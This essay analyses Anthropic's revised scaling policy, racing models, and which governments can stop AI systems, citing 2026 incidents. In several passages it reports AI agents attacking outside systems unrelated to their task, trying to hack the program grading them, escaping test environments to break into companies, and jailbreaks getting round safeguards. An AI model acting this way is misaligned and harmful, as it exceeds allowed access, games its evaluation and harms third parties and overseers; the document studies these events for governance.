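Karnofsky also gives the most detailed account of what the old policy achieved. Users can often "jailbreak" a model, using patterns of dialogue that get it to break its own rules. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritized a defence called Constitutional Classifiers largely because of the pressure the policy created.

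Once the classifiers had been invented, engineers had to build them into the company's products and keep the running costs down. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who got exemptions, and arranged for partners selling the models on other platforms to run the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. They worked towards the same standard because the policy stated the goal publicly and one official was responsible for it. The company also published a report on the protections in May 2025, and staff who later wanted to weaken one would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

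The results in computer security were mixed. The policy led Anthropic to build up its defences faster, with a focus on preventing theft of model weights. One of the main measures limited how much data could leave its systems at once. Karnofsky thinks this may have drawn effort away from less glamorous improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks. He also isn't sure the work on jailbreaks was worth all the attention it received.

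His judgement about what would have happened without the policy is hard to check. But Anthropic also reports that it developed better classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard, and that some other companies have introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. The policy helped Anthropic attach conditions to its releases, but there is much less evidence that it would have made the company stop.

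### Did Anthropic break its word?

Critics argue that a promise doesn't bind a company when it matters if the company can rewrite it whenever keeping it becomes too expensive. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, argued that the old policy never really set out when Anthropic would pause, because it left out the decisive condition, which was whether the company's leaders still thought pausing was a good idea.

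Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), focuses on what people had been led to believe. He quotes an online exchange in which a critic complained that the original policy didn't say when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus. Mowshowitz thinks people relied on these assurances and were therefore more willing to accept Anthropic's part in the race to build powerful AI, which benefited the company.

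Mowshowitz does not think Anthropic should have kept a bad promise for its own sake, and he credits it for announcing the change openly instead of quietly breaking its word later. Habryka also thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, since in his view it was never workable for a company with Anthropic's aims. Both still want to hold the company responsible for having made the promise, and both think the episode will make people less willing to trust the next promise.

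Karnofsky replies that the plan always relied on regulation. He lists three original goals for policies like Anthropic's: to make companies work urgently on protections, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a long voluntary pause was never a core goal, and he thinks it would be bad for careful companies to slow down alone while others carried on. His earlier Carnegie primer supports this account, since it describes if-then commitments as a possible basis for regulation and warns that careful developers could fall behind if others ignored them. Hubinger has since said, similarly, that the strategy depended heavily on the policies turning into regulation, which he now considers extremely unlikely, and that people should expect less from the strategy as a result.

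This reply defends Karnofsky more convincingly than it defends Anthropic. The primer described an escape clause for competition, but the first version of Anthropic's policy had only the narrow exception for an emergency. Habryka likewise found Karnofsky consistent but the employees he had talked to misleading. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone. He adds that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what, or of who made important plans because of it.

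He also rejects the idea that Anthropic could change the policy at any time. He began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. So the old promise did delay the revision, and it led the company to adopt protections that were feasible for it, but the leadership removed the implied duty to pause before any test result had triggered it.

### An outside assessment, and later versions

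Williams and Freund, at the research organisation GovAI, disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act. They don't expect the same response to a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptably high and then justifies release anyway.

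They were less worried than other critics because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. In their view, the company could keep the commitment and fall behind its rivals, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it, explain why and publish more information. They prefer the third option, and think the second would have given the company a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when the models added a lot.

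Anthropic now publishes more information, but it still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest inexpensive ways to make the company more accountable, such as setting minimum spending or staff for the Roadmap's goals and requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. They also say Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believes the real problem is that developers can't hold back alone. They fear that other companies will treat version 3.0 as permission to weaken their commitments without publishing anything in return.

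Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, less than six weeks after version 3.0, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July. The July version still has separate sections for industry recommendations, the Roadmap and Risk Reports, along with an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

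## Does competition between developers make the evidence useless?

Escape clauses exist because a developer that stops alone may only make room for somebody less careful. Critics of decision-support research take this worry further and argue that an accurate warning changes nothing, even when it reaches managers who are free to act on it. Their futility argument has five steps:

1. A developer that withholds a dangerous system loses ground to its rivals.
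2. One of those rivals releases a comparable system.
3. The harm that the first developer wanted to prevent therefore happens anyway.
4. The developer expects this, so it releases its system whatever the test showed.
5. Producing the evidence was a waste of effort.

Carlsmith describes the pressure behind the argument. One developer may be cautious and good at evaluating risk while another is neither, and each may take greater risks for fear that the other could gain power or market share.

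Even if every step of the argument held, customers such as the hospital could still use the evidence; it would be wasted only on the developer. The argument also assumes that if one developer holds back a system, a rival is certain to release a comparable one, when there is only some probability of that.

### How likely does substitution have to be?

In the invented example, withholding every flagged system avoided 40 in expected harm per system tested and cost 9.5 in lost benefits, but that calculation left rivals out. Let r be the probability that a rival fills the gap with a system that is dangerous in the same way, and suppose the harm happens only once however many developers release. Criminals who want to break into hospital networks, for instance, may need only one capable model. Withholding then prevents the harm only if no rival steps in, so the net gain is:

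40(1 − r) − 9.5

The gain is 10.5 at r = 0.5 and falls to zero at about r = 0.76. A developer that cares about the harm should therefore withhold flagged systems even when a rival is somewhat more likely than not to replace them. Above about r = 0.76, competition makes the evidence useless, and anything that lowers r below that threshold makes it useful again.

The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers:

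| Change to the example | Withholding pays if r is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.76 |
| The test wrongly flags 5% of safe systems instead of 10% | 0.88 |
| Losing ground costs the developer another 10 per system tested | 0.51 |
| The system that takes its place is twice as dangerous | 0.38 |
| The developer counts only a quarter of the harm | 0.05 |

Better tests raise the threshold because false alarms are the only downside of withholding in the original example. In the last row, the developer ignores three quarters of the harm and would gain only 0.5 by withholding even if it had no competitors, so making it liable for the damage would do more to encourage withholding than slowing down a rival would.

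The case of the more dangerous replacement comes up often in arguments about Anthropic. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) contains an extract from an essay by Dario Amodei, and a reader called RogerDearnaley defended Amodei's refusal to stop alone. He supposed that things have about an 80% chance of going right if your company builds advanced AI quickly, and only about 60% if anyone else in the race does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet, because the rival is twice as likely to fail.

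This reasoning only works if going first stops the rival from releasing its system. If the rival would release it anyway, the careful company wouldn't cause that release by holding back. Every developer also has an incentive to think of itself as the careful one, and if they all do, each will conclude that it is safer to carry on.

Two assumptions in the formula favour the futility argument. The first is that two dangerous systems do no more damage than one. They may do more, in which case withholding one is worth something even if r is 1. The second is that the 9.5 is lost, although customers may get much the same benefits from the rival. If the rival replaces the benefits as well as the harm, the net gain to society is 30.5(1 − r), which is positive unless substitution is certain. When r is between 0.76 and 1, a regulator would therefore have a reason to enforce the warning even though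 the developer would lose by obeying it.

### Can knowing more make a race more dangerous?

Some theorists have found that information can do worse than go to waste. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model works like this:

- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
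- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

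A large µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With n teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the added risk balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is above 1, the team chooses full safety.

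If each team knows only its own capability x, its safety level is x/(en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1, so the least capable teams take the fewest precautions. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, with the same limit. The leader therefore takes fewer precautions the closer its rival is, and is completely safe only with a lead of at least e.

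Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams have no information. Publishing what each team privately knows can raise or lower the risk, as the first and last rows show. With no information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60%, a larger increase than information causes anywhere in the table. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and reducing enmity. They also consider keeping capabilities secret when enmity is high, but warn that secrecy can hinder trust.

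The result is a problem for some decision-support research, because publishing comparable scores for the leading models, as METR does with its chart of task lengths, makes a race more like the one in the right-hand column. But closing METR wouldn't bring back the conditions in the left-hand column, since developers have commercial reasons to measure their own models and advertise the results.

The model also leaves out the kind of evidence in the hospital case. Every team already knows exactly how much risk it takes by cutting corners, so it cannot learn anything about danger from a test. The teams choose once and cannot negotiate or check on one another.

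*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states competing to introduce a military technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. The model varies how decisive a race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. In the 2013 model the top score always wins, which is as decisive as a race can be. The 2023 paper also finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects, one of which is that states compete less when they learn they are far apart. Whether a public score raises the danger therefore depends partly on how large a gap it reveals.

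Another model, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is more directly relevant to substitution. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In this model, a rival that can build a dangerous system won't necessarily release it.

### Evidence about danger and about what rivals are doing

Rivals can treat a capability score as a target to beat. Evidence of danger can instead give them a reason for caution if the danger comes from something they also do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei used an incident at OpenAI this way. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that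 every frontier developer should act as if this one had happened to it.

Suppose a finding like this persuades a rival that its own next system may be dangerous, and r falls from 0.9 to 0.5. In the invented example, the net gain from withholding a flagged system rises from −5.5 to 10.5. The first developer's warning is now worth acting on, even though the developer has learned nothing new about its own system.

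Economic theory gives some support to this possibility. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms earn more as their own technology improves and less as their rivals' does, but progress at the frontier exposes all of them to the same disaster. If the risk is high relative to profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. Convincing evidence that the risk is high could therefore persuade firms that would otherwise race regardless to accept a mutual halt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly models governments that either pause completely or race with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. Self-interest could lead them to a moratorium, depending on how much the winner gains and how uncertain the technology is. A government that believed the risk was 1% might choose differently.

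Evidence of danger does less to restrain a rival that expects others to suffer the harm. A developer whose model helps criminals attack hospitals may lose little itself, whereas an AI system that escapes human control could threaten its maker along with everyone else. Many findings also reveal a capability along with the danger. If a test showed that a model could help attack hospitals, one reader would learn that the model is unsafe, and another would learn that a valuable skill is within reach. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing a detailed account of how a safeguard failed while revealing less about how to build the skill.

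Even firms that all want a mutual halt have to know whether the others have stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that can't observe this well end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that another gives up first. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic finds it very hard to know what protections its competitors have, or even how capable their models are during training or internal use. Outsiders have the same trouble with Anthropic. In November 2026, it announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article in the Tech Trenches newsletter, pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or would see the new one.

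Decision-support research could help here by providing information about how developers behave. In his September essay, Amodei calls for embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as a developer's own employees, and describes them as the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. If their reports convinced each developer that the others were keeping such a promise, r would fall even though nobody had learned anything new about the models.

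### How far apart are the developers?

A rival can step in quickly only if it is close behind. Amodei estimated in November 2026 that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American lead over China at about seven months and attributes it to roughly ten times as much computing power. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* also describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in model intelligence.

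Anthropic has an interest in these estimates because a small gap makes a six-week delay look like a greater sacrifice, and a close Chinese rival strengthens its argument for restricting chip exports. Transformer's figure falls within Amodei's range, but it also supports an argument for export controls. All these figures describe general ability, whereas the hospital case depends on the ability to break into networks, where a rival could be further ahead or further behind.

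With gaps of this size, r depends heavily on how long a developer waits. If the nearest rival is three months behind, it probably won't have a comparable system by the end of a six-week hold, but it could easily have one within a year. The futility argument is therefore much stronger against withholding a system indefinitely than against a short delay. Six weeks may be enough to add a filter, retrain the model or help hospitals fix the weaknesses the test exposed. Transformer similarly argues that a seven-month national lead gives the government and companies time to strengthen their defences.

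The faster a developer is progressing, the more progress it gives up by delaying. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before.

There is also direct evidence that developers lose ground by waiting:

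- In June 2026, Willison (2026) published a passage by the policy analyst Dean Ball arguing that developers recover a significant share of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink.
- Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its gains in capability relative to competitors, according to Tech Trenches.
- The same article quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

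But investors don't always punish a delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the six-week postponement. An index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is not good evidence that investors welcomed the delay.

A developer that loses its lead may also become less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led to less safe development in a simplified AI race. If real developers behave the same way, a company that pauses alone could be safer during the pause but more reckless afterwards, when it is trying to catch up.

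### Would rivals treat a pause as a warning?

The gaps show how soon a rival could replace a withheld system, but not whether it would choose to. When Karnofsky defended Anthropic's revised policy in February 2026, he thought some companies not far behind the frontier would see a unilateral pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If Anthropic stopped and raised the alarm, he expected it to look deluded and its competitors to raise money and recruit more easily.

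Karnofsky didn't name the companies, which makes the claim hard to check. He also argued that the situation doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in which both sides would be better off if both held back, but each gains by racing whatever the other does. Yet a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also exploit a unilateral pause. Karnofsky's prediction is a good reason not to promise to stop alone, but it doesn't show that rivals would reject an agreement for everyone to stop.

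Karnofsky also argued that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose such an agreement, because it gives up the most by stopping. When a company in fourth place calls for a halt, people can suspect it of trying to avoid defeat. On this view, a developer that pauses alone and falls behind loses some of its ability to bring about a wider pause.

Staying in the lead pushes others to go faster. Amodei (2026) acknowledges this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but says Anthropic can do more to move other companies towards better safety practices when it is ahead. He adds that a company can still set an example from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's approach draws competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety, and that the safety standard it offers them is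 still far too low.

A leader's offer also has to be believable. Anthropic had already withdrawn one implied promise to pause, so its rivals have reason to ask what would make it keep another. A leader's best offer is probably to stop if others do and to let outsiders verify that it has. This would fit the result in *Racing to Ruin*, and the leader would lose little if everyone else refused.

There are some signs that rivals will at least discuss limits. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that a few hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans. A company gives up much less by publishing a proposal than by delaying a product, so the proposal reveals little about what OpenAI would do if Anthropic stopped. Amodei wrote in September that some forms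 of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, and by November he had concluded that only legislation could ensure that most developers complied.

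## Who has the power to stop or restrict an AI system today?

Amodei's conclusion that only legislation could bind most developers leaves open how much existing law can already do. A warning like the hospital report can prevent harm only if it reaches somebody with good answers to these questions:

1. Do they see the evidence, or can they demand it?
2. May they lawfully stop or restrict the system?
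3. Can they act before the harm happens?
4. Have they ever done so?

A "no" to the last question is the least serious, since every new power starts out unused. But developers may doubt that anyone will exercise such a power, and plan accordingly. In December 2026, the answers looked like this:

| Actor | Sees the evidence? | May lawfully act? | In time? | Has done so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' managers | Yes, before anyone else | Yes, at any stage | Yes, even during training | Yes |
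| Developers' boards | What managers pass on | Yes, by overruling managers | If they hear in time | Rarely visible from outside |
| European Commission | Can demand it | Yes, within the EU market | Before an EU release, but doubtful during training | No, only information requests |
| US federal government | No general right to it | Through export controls, on disputed grounds | Within hours, but after release | Yes, in June 2026 |
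| California | Published plans and incident reports | Fines, but no power over release | No | No |
| New York | Law not yet in force | Law not yet in force | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | If developers agree | No | Only by persuasion | No |
| China's authorities | For services offered to the public | Yes, they can suspend a service | Before a public launch, but not during research | Unclear |

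### Managers and boards

A developer's managers see test results first and need nobody's permission to act on them. They can stop a training run, hold back a release or switch off a model that customers are already using. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six ways of governing AI and noted that several developers have delayed or restricted releases because of their own evaluations. He accepts that this capacity for self-correction is real, but no outsider can correct the companies, and he gave voluntary commitments the worst ratings of the six.

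A board can overrule managers, but it depends on them for information. A director who learns about the hospital test a week after the launch can only limit the damage. Outsiders know even less. Rost notes that when OpenAI dissolved a team working on the control of very advanced AI in 2024 and senior safety researchers left, no outside body had a procedure for demanding an explanation.

### What the European Commission can do

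Writing about voluntary commitments in April 2026, Rost claimed that "no institution can compel a frontier lab to modify, delay, or withdraw a deployment". In the same paper, he wrote that the European Union's AI Act includes a power to withdraw systems that break its rules, but he doubted that most member states had authorities able to use it. In February, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had found that most efforts to manage AI risks were voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions were starting to turn them into law.

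The Commission itself, through its AI Office, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so these powers don't depend on the member states. They took effect on 2 August 2026. The Act sets them out as a series of steps:

- **Asking.** Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and other information from a model's provider, the company that puts it on the market.
- **Testing.** Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate a "systemic risk". Such risks include chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The Commission can appoint independent experts, demand access to the model or its source code, and fine a provider that refuses.
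- **Acting.** Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the provider obey the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a provider that doesn't comply with a request. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with sales of €50 billion would risk a fine of €1.5 billion. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission can also cut a company off from the EU market. Rost's claim is therefore out of date as a description of the law in Europe.

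The Act also requires evidence for some uses of this power. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 doesn't set this condition for withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate", but a provider would presumably contest a withdrawal based on suspicion alone.

Withdrawal under Article 93 of the EU AI Act affects only the European market. Criminals elsewhere could still use a withdrawn model to attack a hospital in Lyon. A developer might change the model everywhere to avoid losing its European customers, but the Act doesn't require it to.

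The Commission's power over unreleased models is less clear. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations. Both sets of attacks began in tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. The Act has exemptions for research, but people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

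### Five months without an order

The Commission learned of these incidents early. Officials said that both companies had told them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It then moved slowly:

- **August:** The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. Another went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data.
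- **October:** Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, spoke publicly about the safety requests. The AI Office had judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Euronews' reporting as retold in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).
- **November:** The Commission asked both companies for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the questions, which covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

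Bloomberg reported late in the year that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings, possibly not until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So in the five months after the attacks, it had not ordered a developer to change, delay or withdraw a model.

Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are often only a few months apart. At the Commission's pace, a rival could have released a comparable system before the Commission issued an order against the first one. But these cases aren't a fair test of how fast the Commission could block a launch, because they were its first, the attacks were already over, and officials had to work out whether the law applied at all. Officials wouldn't face that last question if they had a clear evaluation of a model about to go on sale in Europe.

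The AI Office is adding 38 people for this work, according to AP. Politics may hold it back more than staffing. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences after the Commission said it would fine Google €890 million under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. By that estimate, the Commission has until about February 2027 to show that it will do more than ask questions.

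### Who decides that a risk is acceptable?

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which covers development as well as release. A company can sign it to show that it complies with the Act, or show this by other means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to Soares. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign.

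Under that chapter, a company goes ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must first reduce them, which may mean withholding or withdrawing the model. This looks a lot like the promise to pause that Anthropic, a signatory, dropped from its own policy in February 2026.

The two are compatible because the company itself writes the criteria for acceptable risk into its safety framework, arranges the tests and decides whether the results meet the criteria. Karnofsky's worry that a duty to stop makes a company less honest about danger applies here too.

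The rule therefore has the form of an if-then commitment, but the developer decides whether the condition has been met. The Commission can question that decision by testing the model under Article 92, but otherwise it relies mainly on what the company has told it. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups object that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to develop the capacity to check those declarations, for instance on evaluation results and the use of computing power. They also want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if needed, fines and removal from the market.

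Virkkunen has also put responsibility on companies. Asked about warnings from inside the industry that AI might wipe out humanity, she said the warnings could be marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

Article 93 contains a stronger mechanism. If a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the Commission, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case. For example, a developer might promise not to sell any model that can break into a hospital network unaided until a filter reliably blocks such requests. Once the Commission made this if-then commitment binding, the developer could not drop it unilaterally, but the developer would have to offer it first. The Commission has not yet made any commitments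 binding under Article 93.

### The American order of June 2026

The United States has no comparable law for general-purpose models, yet its government has already forced a developer to take two off the market. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order itself did not bar Americans from using them. Rost's claim was therefore out of date even before the EU's powers began.

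The Commerce Department acted under export law. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes an "is informed" letter, in which the department tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invoked a 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department has often sent such letters to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the legal site Just Security.

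It is doubtful that this law covers AI models that run on a company's own servers. Fable 5's customers receive its answers but not the model itself. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that the department could have tried to control the answers, since the company clearly releases those to users. But the letter targeted the models themselves, and the department had previously held that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology.

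Forecast International therefore doubted in *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) that the order would survive a court challenge by Anthropic. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that neither side explained what had changed technically.

The government acted on a finding that somebody had got around Fable 5's safeguards. It credited the discovery to a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon. The letter gave no details, and Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted by Forecast International, objected that the directive followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release.

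The government had ample power in this case and used it within days of the launch, but neither the public nor, at first, Anthropic could judge whether the evidence justified the order. Critics usually complain of the reverse, that the evidence is available but nobody has the power to act on it. Without a stated threshold, evaluators don't know what they would have to show to trigger another order, and developers don't know what would prevent one. Better public evidence would have been useful here because the government was able to act.

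Export law also leaves large gaps. The order restricted access by foreign nationals, so American staff could have kept training and using the same models inside the company. It also came after the public had started using them. The federal government has since gained little formal power. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary, and nothing published by early October gave the president's new AI task force a role in enforcing it, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The task force's first job is to write a report, due within 120 days, recommending ways to strengthen the federal response to incidents under existing authorities, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026).

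### American states, Britain and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. Rost calls these the first mandatory incident reports for frontier models, but notes that the law gives California no authority over whether a developer releases a model. The law also does not require an independent audit.

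SB 53 gives company promises some legal force. A large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework says that the company will withhold a model in certain circumstances, releasing it anyway could be illegal. But the company can change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could still have made its February revision under this law. A $1 million penalty is also small compared with what a company that earns billions could gain from a successful launch.

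New York's RAISE Act, which likewise relies on published frameworks and incident reports, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no official can enforce it yet.

The UK AI Security Institute is nearly the opposite case, with expert testers but no legal powers. Ministers set it up in 2023 without legislation. It has tested some models before release because developers gave it access, but Rost notes that it cannot demand information, require changes or block a release it considers unsafe. If a developer refuses access, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. A proposed bill would make evaluation mandatory, but it had not passed by early 2026. The Institute publishes its testing software, so other evaluators can use its methods whatever happens to the Institute.

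The Institute's findings can stop or restrict a model only if someone else acts on them. A developer's managers may act on a private warning, and a foreign regulator could act on a published one.

China's authorities have broader formal powers over services offered to the public. Under interim measures from 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The authorities can suspend a service if a provider refuses to correct a breach or if the breach is serious. The measures don't cover research on systems that a company hasn't offered to the Chinese public, which is the stage at which the July attacks happened. Rost left China out of his comparison because he could not read the regulations in Chinese. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Chinese officials would suspend a leading model over a dangerous test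 result.

### Testers with days instead of weeks

Outside testers usually have no legal right to access a model. In July 2026, some told Axios that they were getting far less time to test models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several testers often share a single connection to the model with a usage cap, which they reach before they can finish a large evaluation.

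Tests are also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said his firm had been asked for a harder test of hacking ability, in which models must exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier developer told him its model could simply look for new flaws on the open internet.

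The damage can be proportionally larger than the lost time. Suppose that in the invented example a rushed test catches only 40% of dangerous systems instead of 80%, but still wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Its value to a developer that acts on every warning falls from 30.5 to 10.5. Halving the detection rate cuts the value by about two-thirds, because false alarms still subtract the same amount.

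Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said the tests were short and access was limited because companies let testers in voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. A tester who publishes an embarrassing result may fear losing access to the next model. An evaluator the Commission appoints under Article 92 would be in a stronger position, since the developer must give access or face a fine. But the Commission needs legal grounds for such an evaluation and has not yet announced one.

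Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, thinks testing just before release comes too late. A capable model that doesn't share its developers' goals could do harm during training or internal tests, as the July attacks illustrated. He and some other evaluators want outside testing during training. At that stage, managers at the company building the system still hold almost all the power to stop it.

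## What did developers and governments do when evidence of danger arrived in 2026?

In 2026, managers repeatedly used that power to stop training runs, hold back finished models and restrict what others could do. The US government also intervened in two releases, both in June. Some of these decisions followed tests, which can give warning before anyone is harmed, but others followed break-ins, after the first victims had already been harmed.

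### How a test by Amazon took Fable 5 off the market

Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public from February to June because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous. During that time, selected organisations used the model while Anthropic worked on safeguards. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

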